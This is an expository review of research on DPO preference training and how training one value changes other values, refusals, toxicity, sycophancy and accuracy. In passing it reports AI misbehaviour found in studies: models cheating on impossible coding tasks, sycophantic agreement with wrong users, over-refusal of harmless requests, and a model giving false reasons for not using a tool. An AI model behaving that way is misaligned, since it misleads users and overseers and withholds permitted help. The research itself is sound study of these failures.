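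Later work mostly accepts that squeezing happens but disagrees about the cause. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, attributes it to rejected answers that are too easy. The weight in the DPO gradient shrinks on such pairs, but often not enough to eliminate the push against the rejected answer. On this view, preference training isn't inherently flawed, and developers need only regulate that push. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves sharply, where pushes against rejected answers make errors grow fast. It proposes calculating each step from a nearby point where the loss is worse, which steers training away from such directions. The two explanations are compatible, since easy rejected answers could cause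 the problem and sharp curvature could make it grow.

### Training past the best point

Over-optimisation occurs when training first improves a model's answers and then makes them worse, even though the quantity being optimised keeps improving. DPO's implicit reward contains mistakes, just as a separate reward model does, and they affect the model's answers more strongly as it moves further from the reference model.

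This pattern fits the earlier finding that a β slightly below 0.1 can help, while a much lower one degrades the model. The win rates above are weaker evidence because they compare two models that were both still training. They peak after four passes, but that can't show whether either model got worse. Displacement and squeezing would both produce a late decline, since each lowers the probability of good answers that the loss doesn't protect.

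Stopping early or raising β can't fix every fault. In the three-answer example from Gopalan and colleagues, correct labels lowered the average reward even under the assumption of perfect optimisation and a high β, so pushing too hard wasn't the cause.

Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, gives each answer in the data an extra adjustable number δ and uses the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)+\delta_c-\delta_r\big)$$

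The extra numbers account for the part of the reward that the model can't express, so training doesn't have to distort the model's answers to fit that part. Without a limit, the numbers could fit every label and leave the model nothing to learn. A penalty therefore discourages using them for anything the model could learn. When β is high enough, this method provably leads to nearly the same model as ideal tuning with a reward model.

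AuxDPO scored 39.3% on the MMLU-Pro test, well above DPO, IPO and DPO-Positive, and beat DPO in all 12 ranking comparisons. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and were trained on general preferences or exam answers. An honesty dataset would be a harder test, because its labels all favour the honest answer and AuxDPO's extra numbers don't stop the reward gap from growing.

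## What happens to the model's other values?

Training a model on one value also changes how it treats values the labels didn't cover. Andy Liu et al. measured this value generalisation by testing each of their single-value models on all 66 values on their list. Most of the other values changed less than the trained one, but some changed a lot.

### One model for each value

The 49 DPO runs on each of the four neutral SFT models produced 196 models to test. Each run made one pass over its pairs (250 training steps) at β = 0.1, so the training was fairly gentle.

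Andy Liu et al. also trained a set of models with SFT alone. For each value, a Qwen model wrote 5,000 example conversations under instructions to put that value above everything else, and the base models were trained directly on them. The comparisons with DPO use the 49 values that both sets share.

To write the test scenarios, they took all 2,145 pairs of values, dropped 116 whose descriptions were very similar, and generated 20 scenarios for each remaining pair. After filtering, 11,188 scenarios were left. In one, a gardener in Charlotte has a frost warning and a lot of contradictory advice about pruning roses, and demands a clear yes or no. The model can confidently recommend light pruning and tell the gardener not to bother asking a local expert, or it can presumably admit that it isn't sure. Each value appears in an average of about 339 scenarios, and the model's adherence to a value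 is its mean score across those scenarios.

### The generalisation score

If adherence to a value is $a$ before training and $a'$ afterwards, the generalisation score is

$$G=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[3mm]\dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

The score expresses a gain as a share of the largest possible gain, and a loss as a share of the largest possible loss. It is 1 if the model ends up always following the value and −1 if it ends up never following it.

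| Adherence before | Adherence after | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.30 | +0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | +0.05 | +0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

As the last two rows show, when a model already follows a value closely, a small rise looks large and an equal fall almost disappears, so random variation in the test can look like improvement. This matters more for averages than for the order of the effects, which changes little. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, ranking the effects by the plain change in adherence gave nearly the same result (a correlation of 0.97).

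### How large the side effects are

Across the four base models and two training methods, the average score for the trained value itself ranged from 0.26 to 0.42, meaning that training closed about a quarter to two-fifths of the gap.

The paper gives more detail for DPO on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the trained value moved by 0.33 on average and the 65 other values moved by 0.18, regardless of direction. In plain adherence, these figures are 0.17 and 0.10. Andy Liu et al. call the training generally targeted because the trained value moved most. This is true on average, but the other values still moved more than half as far.

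The paper reports the worst loss as a score of −0.79, a plain change of −0.70, and −6.20 on an older score that divides every change by $1-a$. All three figures are consistent with adherence to a single value falling from about 0.89 to 0.19. The paper shows the individual effects as heatmaps, and its text doesn't say which values gained or lost the most.

It also doesn't count the losses, but we can work out a minimum from the two scores. The average size of an effect on another value is 0.38 on the older score and 0.18 on the new one. Both scores treat gains the same way, so losses must account for the whole difference. Even if every loss had been as bad as −6.20, at least 3% of the effects would have to be losses. The true share is surely far higher, partly because of how the test works.

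### Losses that the test requires

When the candle-shop owner has already signed the lease, the honest reply differs from the one that respects the owner's decision. If DPO trains the model to give the honest reply, its score for respecting decisions drops. But the test measures which value takes priority, so the model might still respect the owner's decisions as much as before whenever doing so doesn't conflict with honesty.

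Direct conflict between two values explains very little of the measured losses. On average, any two values conflict in only five or six of the 339 or so scenarios that involve each of them. Even if training on honesty reversed the model's choice in all of those, respect for decisions would fall by less than 0.02. That is far too little to explain an average movement of 0.10, let alone a fall from 0.89 to 0.19.

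A bigger constraint comes from adding up all the values. Suppose the judge gives one point per scenario, to whichever value the model favoured. If value $v$ appears in $n_v$ scenarios, then

$$\sum_v n_v\,a_v=11{,}188$$

both before and after training. Whatever some values gain, the others must lose. If honesty training also lifts 20 related values, the remaining 45 have to pay for it, even if the model has become better in every way that a user would care about. In the Qwen model, losses would then make up about half of all the movement.

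The main results use graded scores, so the total can vary somewhat. But when Andy Liu et al. scored each scenario as a win or a loss, the effects ranked in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.96).

So a negative score means that a value now loses more of its conflicts, though it may still guide the model's behaviour when nothing opposes it. Which values lose is still informative, because the arithmetic doesn't determine whether honesty gains at the expense of brevity or of warmth. A value that drops from 0.89 to 0.19 has started losing to nearly every other value, which is hard to attribute to the arithmetic alone.

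A researcher could separate the two explanations by adding prompts where the model can act on another value without sacrificing the trained one. For example, the shop owner might ask for an opening-day checklist after the model has given its view of the forecast. If the model repeats the lecture, it has become worse at respecting decisions. Training a copy on pairs with random labels would also help, by showing how DPO changes these scores regardless of the value being trained. The study included neither test.

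### DPO and SFT have different side effects

For each base model and method, the effects of training on each of 49 values, tested across 66 values, form a grid. Grids from the same method are very similar. Any two of the four DPO grids correlate at between 0.89 and 0.93, and any two of the SFT grids at between 0.87 and 0.94. A DPO grid and an SFT grid correlate less strongly, at between 0.58 and 0.69.

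Andy Liu et al. take this agreement as a sign that different models organise values in similar ways, but part of it could have other explanations. All four models trained on the same pairs, so they could have learned the same accidental features of the data. DPO may also have some effects regardless of which value is trained. For example, if every copy refused fewer requests, values that favour helping with borderline requests would rise throughout every grid, and the grids would correlate for that reason alone. Subtracting each value's average across the 49 copies would show how much agreement remains.

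The weaker match between DPO and SFT isn't purely due to the methods either. DPO used existing pairs, in which the chosen answer might be only moderately honest, while the SFT examples came from a model instructed to put honesty first. The SFT runs also started from base models that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions.

Some evidence suggests that DPO's changes are more contained than SFT's. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that when two small GPT-2 models were trained on pairs of tasks, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, the DPO updates interfered with each other at most a tenth as much as the SFT updates did. But these models are tiny by current standards, and the paper measured interference between two trained tasks, not changes in an untrained value.

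### Persona vectors

Discovering the side effects by training 49 copies of a model takes a lot of compute, so Andy Liu et al. tried to predict them before training. They mainly used persona vectors, which are directions inside the model that correspond to traits.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To find the persona vector for honesty, a researcher has the model answer questions under two sets of instructions, one asking for honesty and the other for its opposite. They then average the activations at one layer for each set of answers and subtract:

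$$v=\bar h_{\text{for}}-\bar h_{\text{against}}$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the model's activations as it writes should make it more honest, and subtracting one should make it less honest. Lambert explains that the process can start from just a plain-language description of the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that the researchers who introduced persona vectors in 2025 also used them to predict how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's personality.

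Andy Liu et al. generated up to 1,000 answers on each side of every value. In their two smaller models they tried steering at many layers, and kept the layer where it worked best. They then compared the vectors for each pair of values by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(v_1,v_2)=\frac{\langle v_1,v_2\rangle}{\lVert v_1\rVert\,\lVert v_2\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. If honesty and correcting bad advice lie in nearly the same direction, training that pushes the model along one should also push it along the other.

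They tested four other ways of comparing values. The first measured the similarity of the values' written descriptions, and the second applied the same text-comparison software to answers that followed or violated each value. The third trained small updates for and against each value, and the fourth calculated the direction in which a DPO step would push the activations.

### What a correlation of 0.45 leaves unexplained

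The best activation-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for similarity of descriptions. The last column below converts each correlation into the chance of correctly picking the higher of two randomly chosen effects, assuming the data are roughly bell-shaped.

| Basis for the prediction | Rank correlation | Chance of ordering two effects correctly |
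|---|---|---|
| Written descriptions | 0.05 | 52% |
| Best activation methods | 0.45 | 65% |
| Reported ceiling | 0.89 | 86% |

Descriptions of values could mislead. For example, one of the 66 values is to proceed with clear requests without asking unnecessary clarifying questions, and another is to raise concerns and ask the necessary clarifying questions before starting. Their wording overlaps a good deal, but a model trained to ask fewer questions will probably do worse on the second. Comparing example answers worked substantially better than comparing descriptions, even with the same software.

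The ceiling is below 1 because a cosine is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty may help candour about creative work more than the reverse. Andy Liu et al. calculated the ceiling by correlating each grid with a version that averaged the two directions. This makes it rather generous, because the average contains the original number, and even a grid of random numbers would correlate at about 0.7 with its own averaged version. A ceiling of 0.89 implies a correlation of only about 0.6 between the effect of one value on another and the effect in the opposite direction.

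With a correlation of 0.45, the predictions account for about a fifth of the variation in the ranking. They also predict only the order of the effects, so a developer could learn that brevity is more likely to decline than warmth, but not whether either will fall or by how much.

Accidental features of the preference pairs might explain some of the remaining side effects. Andy Liu et al. in effect tested this by recomputing the persona vectors from the DPO pairs. If these features had caused most of the side effects, the new vectors should have predicted them much better, but the improvement was small and could have been chance. This counts against the explanation, though not decisively. The researchers suggest that the generated answers contrast more sharply than the ordinary pairs do, which might have offset the advantage of using the real training data.

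Some of the successful prediction may also come from one or two very broad tendencies. *Where do LLM values come from*, a MATS study of Olmo 3, found that the model's value representations varied mainly along two directions, one from safe to unsafe and the other from emotion to logic. Using only the leading directions sometimes predicted changes slightly better than using all of them. Several of the 66 values involve not refusing something, such as dark fiction or questions about computer security, so here too a predictor could score well just by detecting a change in refusals.

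Andy Liu's *May research note* describes a smaller version of the study, with nine prohibitions such as not telling white lies and not using stereotypes. Persona vectors reached 0.32, compared with about 0.63 for training a different model and measuring its side effects, which takes far more compute. Repeating the training on different random splits of the data gave about 0.8, so some of the unexplained variation was noise, but there was still plenty of room for a better predictor.

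A developer may be able to map values once and reuse the map, since the persona vectors of different models produce similar maps, with an average correlation of 0.84. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also reports that the vectors appear early in pretraining and still work after later training, which may help explain why a base model can be used to predict anything about its fine-tuned copies. However, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether such a map survives fine-tuning or carries over to another model.

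Andy Liu et al. used persona vectors to sort 266 values from real conversations with Claude into four groups, which they call attunement (care for users' feelings and relationships), rigour, stewardship (concern for society and third parties) and integrity. When they sorted the 49 trained values by the same method, values in the same group tended to have similar side effects, more so than values grouped by two existing classifications. However, the boundaries are soft. Groupings from two different models scored only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match.

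### Good traits can spread

The broadest evidence that training good traits improves other behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at OpenAI. The researchers wrote conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields such as health and law. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the trait being tested. They trained a second model on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computing.

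The first model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations of things like deception, cheating at tasks and health advice. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

In a stricter test, all the added conversations were about health. The model trained on them still beat its counterpart on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. For instance, on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The model had evidently learned something more general than how to talk to patients.

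The improvements depended on the reward as well as the conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that seven of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly with the original reward, but none did when they used the same multi-field conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead.

Part of the gain came from the trained model refusing more often. Its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But on the questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

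The tests behind these results measure something different from those of Andy Liu et al., whose results may look much worse. Most of the OpenAI evaluations compare good behaviour with bad, such as honesty with deception, so a model can improve on all of them at once. In the scenarios of Andy Liu et al., both options express a value that the developer wants, so choosing one counts as a loss for the other. A model could become less deceptive, more careful and fairer, and still show dozens of losses on their test. OpenAI also trained 15 traits together and rewarded fresh answers, which is very different from training on 4,000 fixed pairs about one value, so its study doesn't show that single-value DPO would have such wide benefits.

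*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports that in several models, the internal directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and openness to correction tend to point the same way, and away from sycophancy and power-seeking. The pattern was clearest in Gemma and weakest in Qwen. It is a plausible reason why strengthening one good trait would strengthen others. Narrow SFT can also improve behaviour that its examples don't cover. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model trained only to be helpful on examples that followed a written constitution. The model became safer even in categories of harm that they had removed from the examples.

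The spread isn't guaranteed, though. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved AI systems, at a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tasks as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI systems.

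## What happens to safety, agreeableness and accuracy?

Training a model on one value can also change how often it refuses requests, how readily it agrees with users and how often it gets facts wrong. Arora and colleagues looked for such changes across their eight models and 15 values. To measure refusals and human-like language, they gave each trained model a system prompt asking for the target value, then compared it with the original model without that prompt, so either DPO or the prompt could have caused the differences.

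One result in their appendix does separate the effects of the prompt and DPO. They counted how many different values each model expressed across its responses. The prompt alone reduced that number in every model, while DPO alone left it about the same or raised it. With both, the SFT and instruct models gave results much like those with the prompt alone, so the prompt was responsible for at least this side effect.

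### Values that appeared alongside the target

The table covers five of the 15 targets. For each target, it lists the five values that the detector found most often in the SFT and instruct models after both training and prompting.

| Target value | Most frequent values, in order |
|---|---|
| Honesty | Honesty, respect, transparency, fairness, accuracy |
| Empathy | Empathy, understanding, inclusivity, respect, compassion |
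| Creativity | Creativity, innovation, inclusivity, empathy, understanding |
| Justice | Justice, fairness, accountability, equality, transparency |
| Violence | Respect, understanding, inclusivity, justice, empathy |

Some of these are near-synonyms. The detector could use any word, so "creativity" and "innovation" may describe the same passage. Others look like values the models already expressed. Respect is in 12 of the 15 lists, including the one for violence, and empathy or understanding is in 11. The lists don't show how often the original models expressed the same values, so we can't tell whether training a model for honesty made it more respectful.

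The lists for honesty, fairness, justice and legality are the only four that include neither empathy nor understanding. These targets may have moved the responses towards facts and rules and away from feelings, at least on the political topics in the test.

The choice of DPO seems to have mattered little. Arora and colleagues retrained the Mistral instruct model with ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model, and compared how often each value appeared. The frequencies from the two methods had an average correlation of 0.95, with lower correlations for honesty (0.82) and engagement (0.77).

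### Refusing harmful requests

To test safety, Arora and colleagues used AdvBench, a set of 500 instructions that ask for things like threats, misinformation and help with cybercrime. They used a judge model to check whether each response made a reasonable attempt to comply. On average across the eight models, training and prompting for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy increased refusals. Training and prompting for violence, deception or creativity reduced refusals, with creativity reducing them most.

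The prompt may explain why creativity removed refusals so effectively. A model told to be creative could treat a request for a threatening letter as a writing exercise. Running AdvBench with the prompt alone would have tested this, but the paper reports only the combined result. The averages also include base models, which had never learned to refuse. Two of the four source datasets contain safety comparisons, so some of the rise may come from base models learning to refuse.

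DPO alone can certainly affect refusals, and not always in the intended direction, as the failed refusal experiment by Razin, Malladi and colleagues showed.

Studies that used other methods to produce friendly traits found different effects. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) used SFT to make five models warmer, and the models refused AdvBench requests about as often as before. The researchers had guarded against a change by drawing their training conversations equally from six categories, including refusals. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) made a Llama model more joyful by adding a vector to its activations as it wrote. The model then refused less often and gave more usable answers to restricted requests. Prompting it for joy also weakened its safeguards.

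So refusals rose with empathy, stayed the same with warmth and fell with joy. The models, methods and tests all differ, but the results still show that a kinder model isn't necessarily safer.

### Toxic language after training on human values

A model can also cause harm without complying with a harmful request, for example by insulting a group of people while finishing a sentence. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* after fine-tuning 154 copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They trained each copy, without using DPO, first to write arguments that fitted a particular profile of values and then to predict how much someone with that profile would agree with various statements.

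Each profile consisted of importance ratings for ten broad values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, power and hedonism. In fourteen extreme profiles, one value or one group of related values was rated very important and the rest unimportant. The other 140 profiles came from respondents to the European Social Survey.

The table compares these models with the original and with copies fine-tuned on other data. The first measure is how often at least one of ten continuations of a toxic prompt was toxic. The second is how often the model described a member of a disadvantaged or controversial group negatively.

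| Fine-tuning data | Toxic continuation | Negative description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Alpaca instructions | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Grammar correction | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Dialogue summaries | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Value profiles, average of 154 models | 30.9% | 18.5% |

Training on value profiles almost doubled the rate of toxic continuations. The training text doesn't seem to have been toxic, since an automatic scorer scored only 5 of its more than 8,000 passages above 50% for toxicity. But unlike the other datasets, it argues for or against positions on social issues, and learning to argue might make a model harsher whatever values it argues for. Training on dialogue summaries increased negative descriptions more than training on values did, so some of the increase after training on values may have little to do with the values.

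Choi and colleagues also correlated the strength of each value with harmful responses in 25 categories. Hedonism correlated with more sexual content and physical harm, and power with more hate speech but less deception and physical violence. They explained most of these links with studies of people who hold the same values, but found it hard to explain why universalism (concern for all people and for nature) correlated with more deception.

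Ten values and 25 categories make 250 correlations, so some will look significant by chance. The content of the training arguments may account for others. For instance, models that valued stimulation complied less with requests for illegal activity. The researchers trace this to a debate about police entrapment in which both sides took a stern view of criminals.

### Is more refusal safer or only less helpful?

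A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on AdvBench. To find out whether a rise in refusals is an improvement, researchers also have to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Suppose training raises refusals of harmful requests from 80% to 95%. If refusals of harmless requests stay at 2%, the model has become better at telling the two apart, but if they rise to 20%, it has mostly become more reluctant to answer. The AdvBench score is the same in both cases. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, the more reluctant model refuses about 1,200 more harmless requests than before training for every extra harmful one it refuses.

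Arora and colleagues tested only harmful requests, so we can't tell from their results whether the honesty and empathy models became safer or just more cautious. A model trained for legality, for example, might well refuse to explain how to contest a parking fine. The OpenAI experiment that trained beneficial traits with reinforcement learning included everyday chats, and refusals became more common there too, though some may have been justified.

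The closest evidence on DPO concerns chatbots asked to speak from a particular point of view. *When Personas Become Harmful* (Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a model asked to argue against same-sex marriage as someone with traditional religious convictions. The model dismisses a legitimate position if it refuses or argues the opposite, but it may demean gay people if it plays the part too eagerly.

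Shen and colleagues paired controversial topics with personas and had a language model revise both until a commercial chatbot produced something harmful, which happened for about half of the topics. Another model then rewrote the harmful answers to respect UNESCO's principles of global citizenship, such as human rights and respect for diversity. The researchers used the rewritten answers for SFT. For DPO, they used each rewritten answer as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. A judge model scored harm and faithfulness to the persona from 0 to 1. The table averages the scores of five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

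| Condition | Harm | Faithfulness to the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Model never sees the persona | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Persona, no further training | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Persona, SFT | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Persona, DPO | 0.26 | 0.64 |

The first row is by far the safest, but only because the model ignores what the user asked for. In four of the five models, DPO produced less harm than SFT but was also less faithful. In the fifth, a small Gemma model, harm and faithfulness were both slightly higher with DPO.

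A model can score low on faithfulness without refusing. The researchers built these personas to provoke harm, so the DPO models might have followed an ordinary persona well. The judge may also have been lenient, since human annotators found 24% of the persona-based answers it had passed as safe to be harmful.

### More validating and more human-like language

Arora and colleagues measured human-like language with AnthroBench, which covers 14 behaviours, including claiming to have feelings or a body, sharing a life history and validating the user. In one kind of test, a user describes a feeling and asks whether the model can relate, and a judge model checks whether the reply claims a similar experience.

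After training and prompting, the models showed more empathy and validation, whichever of the 15 values was the target. When the target was empathy, models also claimed sentience and emotions more often, and when it was humour, a Mistral model claimed to have a physical form. Expressing desires was the one behaviour that became less common for every value. The researchers attribute this to the original models already doing it a lot.

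If aiming for violence and aiming for empathy both make a model more validating, the cause is probably something all the runs had in common. All the preference pairs came from chat datasets, where sympathetic replies may be preferred. Every system prompt also included an instruction to display a personal quality, which could encourage the model to talk like a person. Prompting for something impersonal, such as short sentences, would have helped separate these explanations.

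The researchers conclude that the models became more sycophantic, but their test doesn't quite show that. It counts a reply as validating if the reply treats the user's feelings, opinions or experiences as legitimate, which a candid reply can also do. For example, a candid reply to the candle-shop owner could acknowledge how much the shop means to them and still point out the missing rent.

Training a model to be helpful could plausibly make it sycophantic. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025), a paper on the limits of training with human feedback, describes sycophancy as helpfulness taken to an extreme, because assuming that the user is right makes a reply seem more helpful. To measure sycophancy, researchers have to test the model with prompts in which the user is wrong.

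### Warmth and wrong answers

In their SFT study, Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then used the rewritten replies to fine-tune GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

The tests covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got 4% to 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages, presumably because it describes particular models under harder conditions.

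A 2026 Oxford Internet Institute summary with the same title gives an example. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

The gap between warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote.

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
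| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the analysis behind the last row, warm models' error rate was 6.8 points higher even on plain questions, so a little over half of the 12.1 points is a general loss of accuracy. The other 5 or so points arise because warm models are more likely to agree with an emotional user who is wrong, such as a discouraged shop owner who writes that sales will surely double every month.

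Several checks suggest that warmth caused the increase in errors. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, the resulting error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the main effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing models to be warm through a system prompt also increased errors, but by smaller and less consistent amounts.

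The training data is a weaker point. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to preserve the facts when it rewrote messages, but they compared only a random sample of 50 with the originals. If GPT-4o sometimes softened a correction, the models learned to do the same. Arora and colleagues' preference pairs for empathy could have the same fault, since the more empathetic answer may also correct the user less. They didn't test their models with users who held false beliefs, so we don't know how large this effect is with DPO.

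### Why standard ability tests can miss these changes

Both studies also ran standard tests of ability, which showed few signs of these problems. In the warmth study, scores on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics) hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

Arora and colleagues found average changes between −0.01 and 0 on MMLU and between −0.03 and +0.05 on GSM8K, and described both as virtually unaffected. The paper doesn't give the units. If these are fractions of 1, as the testing software normally reports them, one model gained 5 percentage points on GSM8K. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and must be reported on a different scale, the changes ranged from −5.6 for the Llama base model to +4.2 for the Llama instruct model. Honesty training in particular raised the instruct models' scores.

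MMLU measures whether a model can pick the right answer from a list. Its questions don't involve a user who is sad, has a mistaken opinion or wants a different answer, so it can't detect when a model keeps all of its knowledge but avoids contradicting people.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because the warm models also made more mistakes on plain questions. Those tests asked for an answer in the model's own words, which leaves room to hedge or be agreeable. GSM8K also asks for written reasoning, yet scores held up, perhaps because maths problems offer less opportunity for tact. The researchers also sampled the open answers with more randomness than the MMLU and GSM8K answers, so format wasn't the only difference. They don't settle which features of a task make the problem appear.

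Arora and colleagues contrast their stable scores with the losses in the warmth study, and suggest that their preference data protected the models because it was designed to improve performance. But in the published version of the warmth study, only one of five models lost much on MMLU, so the two studies mostly agree about standard tests. The warmth study found harm in other tests, most of which Arora and colleagues didn't run.

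### DPO compared with other ways of inducing a trait

If prompting causes many of the side effects, a developer might prefer to train the value with DPO alone, but DPO also has to produce the trait. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared DPO with prompting, SFT and adding a vector to the model's activations, which they call vector injection. The table gives results for a representative version of each method, used to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model express emotions such as joy and anger. Self-report means choosing the target emotion from a list, and a judge model scored coherence from 1 to 5.

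| Method | Open answers showing the emotion | Correct self-report | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 87% | 100% | 4.3 |
| Vector injection, two layers | 75% | 99% | 3.9 |
| SFT | 74% | 47% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 58% | 34% | 3.8 |

The researchers found DPO unstable as well as weak. More training changed the emotion unpredictably and consistently made the writing worse.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to DPO, because the SFT and DPO rows use different training data. SFT used neutral sentences paired with emotional versions, while DPO used social media posts. In a supplementary experiment that trained both on the social media posts, DPO produced the target emotion in 49% of answers, against 34% for SFT, and its writing was more fluent. SFT ran for four times as many steps, which may have hurt its results. Still, much of the gap in the table probably comes from the difference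 in data.

The same caution applies to the personality results. Both DPO and SFT worked well when the model filled in a personality questionnaire, but much worse when it had to respond to a realistic situation or write an essay. The essay result is weak evidence, because the classifier that scored the essays was right only 61% of the time on human writing. The training examples explain much of the gap between the questionnaire and the other tasks. They asked whether the model agreed with a statement such as "I hate new ideas and artistic things", and the answer was yes or no, so the model practised only filling in questionnaires. Pairs of full replies, like the candid and flattering reviews of the business plan, would better test whether DPO can change how a model behaves.

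## How can one value be strengthened with less damage?

Doing less honesty training is the easiest way to reduce its side effects, so a fair comparison between two methods must use models that have become equally honest. Some alternatives keep DPO but add information about other values. Others use SFT on documents about the target value or on examples that explain it. Changing the DPO loss can keep the chosen answers from becoming less likely, but it adds no information about values that the pairs leave out.

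### Mixing in general preference pairs

The simplest thing to add is ordinary preference pairs, which can weaken accidental signals when shuffled in with the honesty pairs. In the earlier example, a missing greeting identified the chosen answer 75% of the time. If the developer adds an equal number of pairs in which greetings don't predict the label, that figure drops to 62.5%. But if all the honesty pairs come from requests for feedback, the model can still learn to be cold when someone asks for feedback and friendly otherwise.

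Some general pairs also favour the dishonest answer. In the datasets that Arora and colleagues used, the honest answer had lost about 55% of the pairs in which only one answer was honest. If a developer mixed equal numbers of honesty pairs and pairs like these, the honest answer would win 72.5% of the time. In the earlier model with one shared parameter, the shift towards candour would then stop at $\log(0.725/0.275)/\beta$, or about 10 at β = 0.1, instead of growing without limit. That is still a large shift, so general pairs can limit the effect of the honesty training without cancelling it. They would limit it less in practice, because in many general pairs the answers don't differ in honesty.

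The best recent evidence for mixing comes from SFT. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described training Gemini 3 Flash to show a list of good traits, partly by using synthetic conversations. Mixing these with the model's usual SFT data helped a lot. When the team trained on synthetic conversations alone, after ordinary SFT, the model was much more likely to behave strangely. The synthetic conversations also contained no tool use, so some models became worse at using tools. This can make a model look safer than it is, because a model that can no longer use a tool may give a false reason for not using it, which a test can wrongly count as a principled refusal.

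### Scoring the other value separately

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced multi-objective DPO, or MODPO. It takes preference pairs for one value and a reward model for each of the others. With honesty pairs, a kindness reward model $r_k$, and weights of $w$ on honesty and $1-w$ on kindness, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w}\big(\rho_\theta(x,y_c)-\rho_\theta(x,y_r)\big)-\frac{1-w}{w}\big(r_k(x,y_c)-r_k(x,y_r)\big)\right)\right]$$

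Suppose the weights are equal and the candid review scores 1 point lower on kindness than the flattering one. At the first step, the expression inside σ is 1 instead of 0, and the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.27 instead of the usual 0.5. If the candid review scored 1 point higher on kindness, the weight would be 0.73. The model therefore learns most from pairs where the more honest answer is also kinder.

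Training on a mixture of honesty and kindness pairs averages the raters' choices, while MODPO averages the rewards. Suppose the true reward gaps in favour of the candid review are 4 for honesty and −1 for kindness. With equal weights, MODPO aims for a gap of 1.5. In the mixture, raters judging honesty would pick the candid review 98% of the time and raters judging kindness 27% of the time. The average is 63%, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.5, so mixing loses most of the strength of the honesty preference.

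Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 examples from a safety dataset, balancing helpfulness against harmlessness. They trained models at six settings of $w$ and plotted the two scores against each other. This is a fair comparison because it shows how much of one value each method loses for a given amount of the other. MODPO did consistently better than mixing the datasets or averaging separately trained models. It did about as well as reinforcement learning on the same two rewards, but took 4 GPU hours per model instead of nearly 14.

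These results are old, and the same reward models labelled the training pairs and scored the answers. The researchers used no human evaluation and balanced at most three objectives. MODPO protects only the values for which a developer has a reward model, so it wouldn't have protected most of the 66 values that Andy Liu et al. tested.

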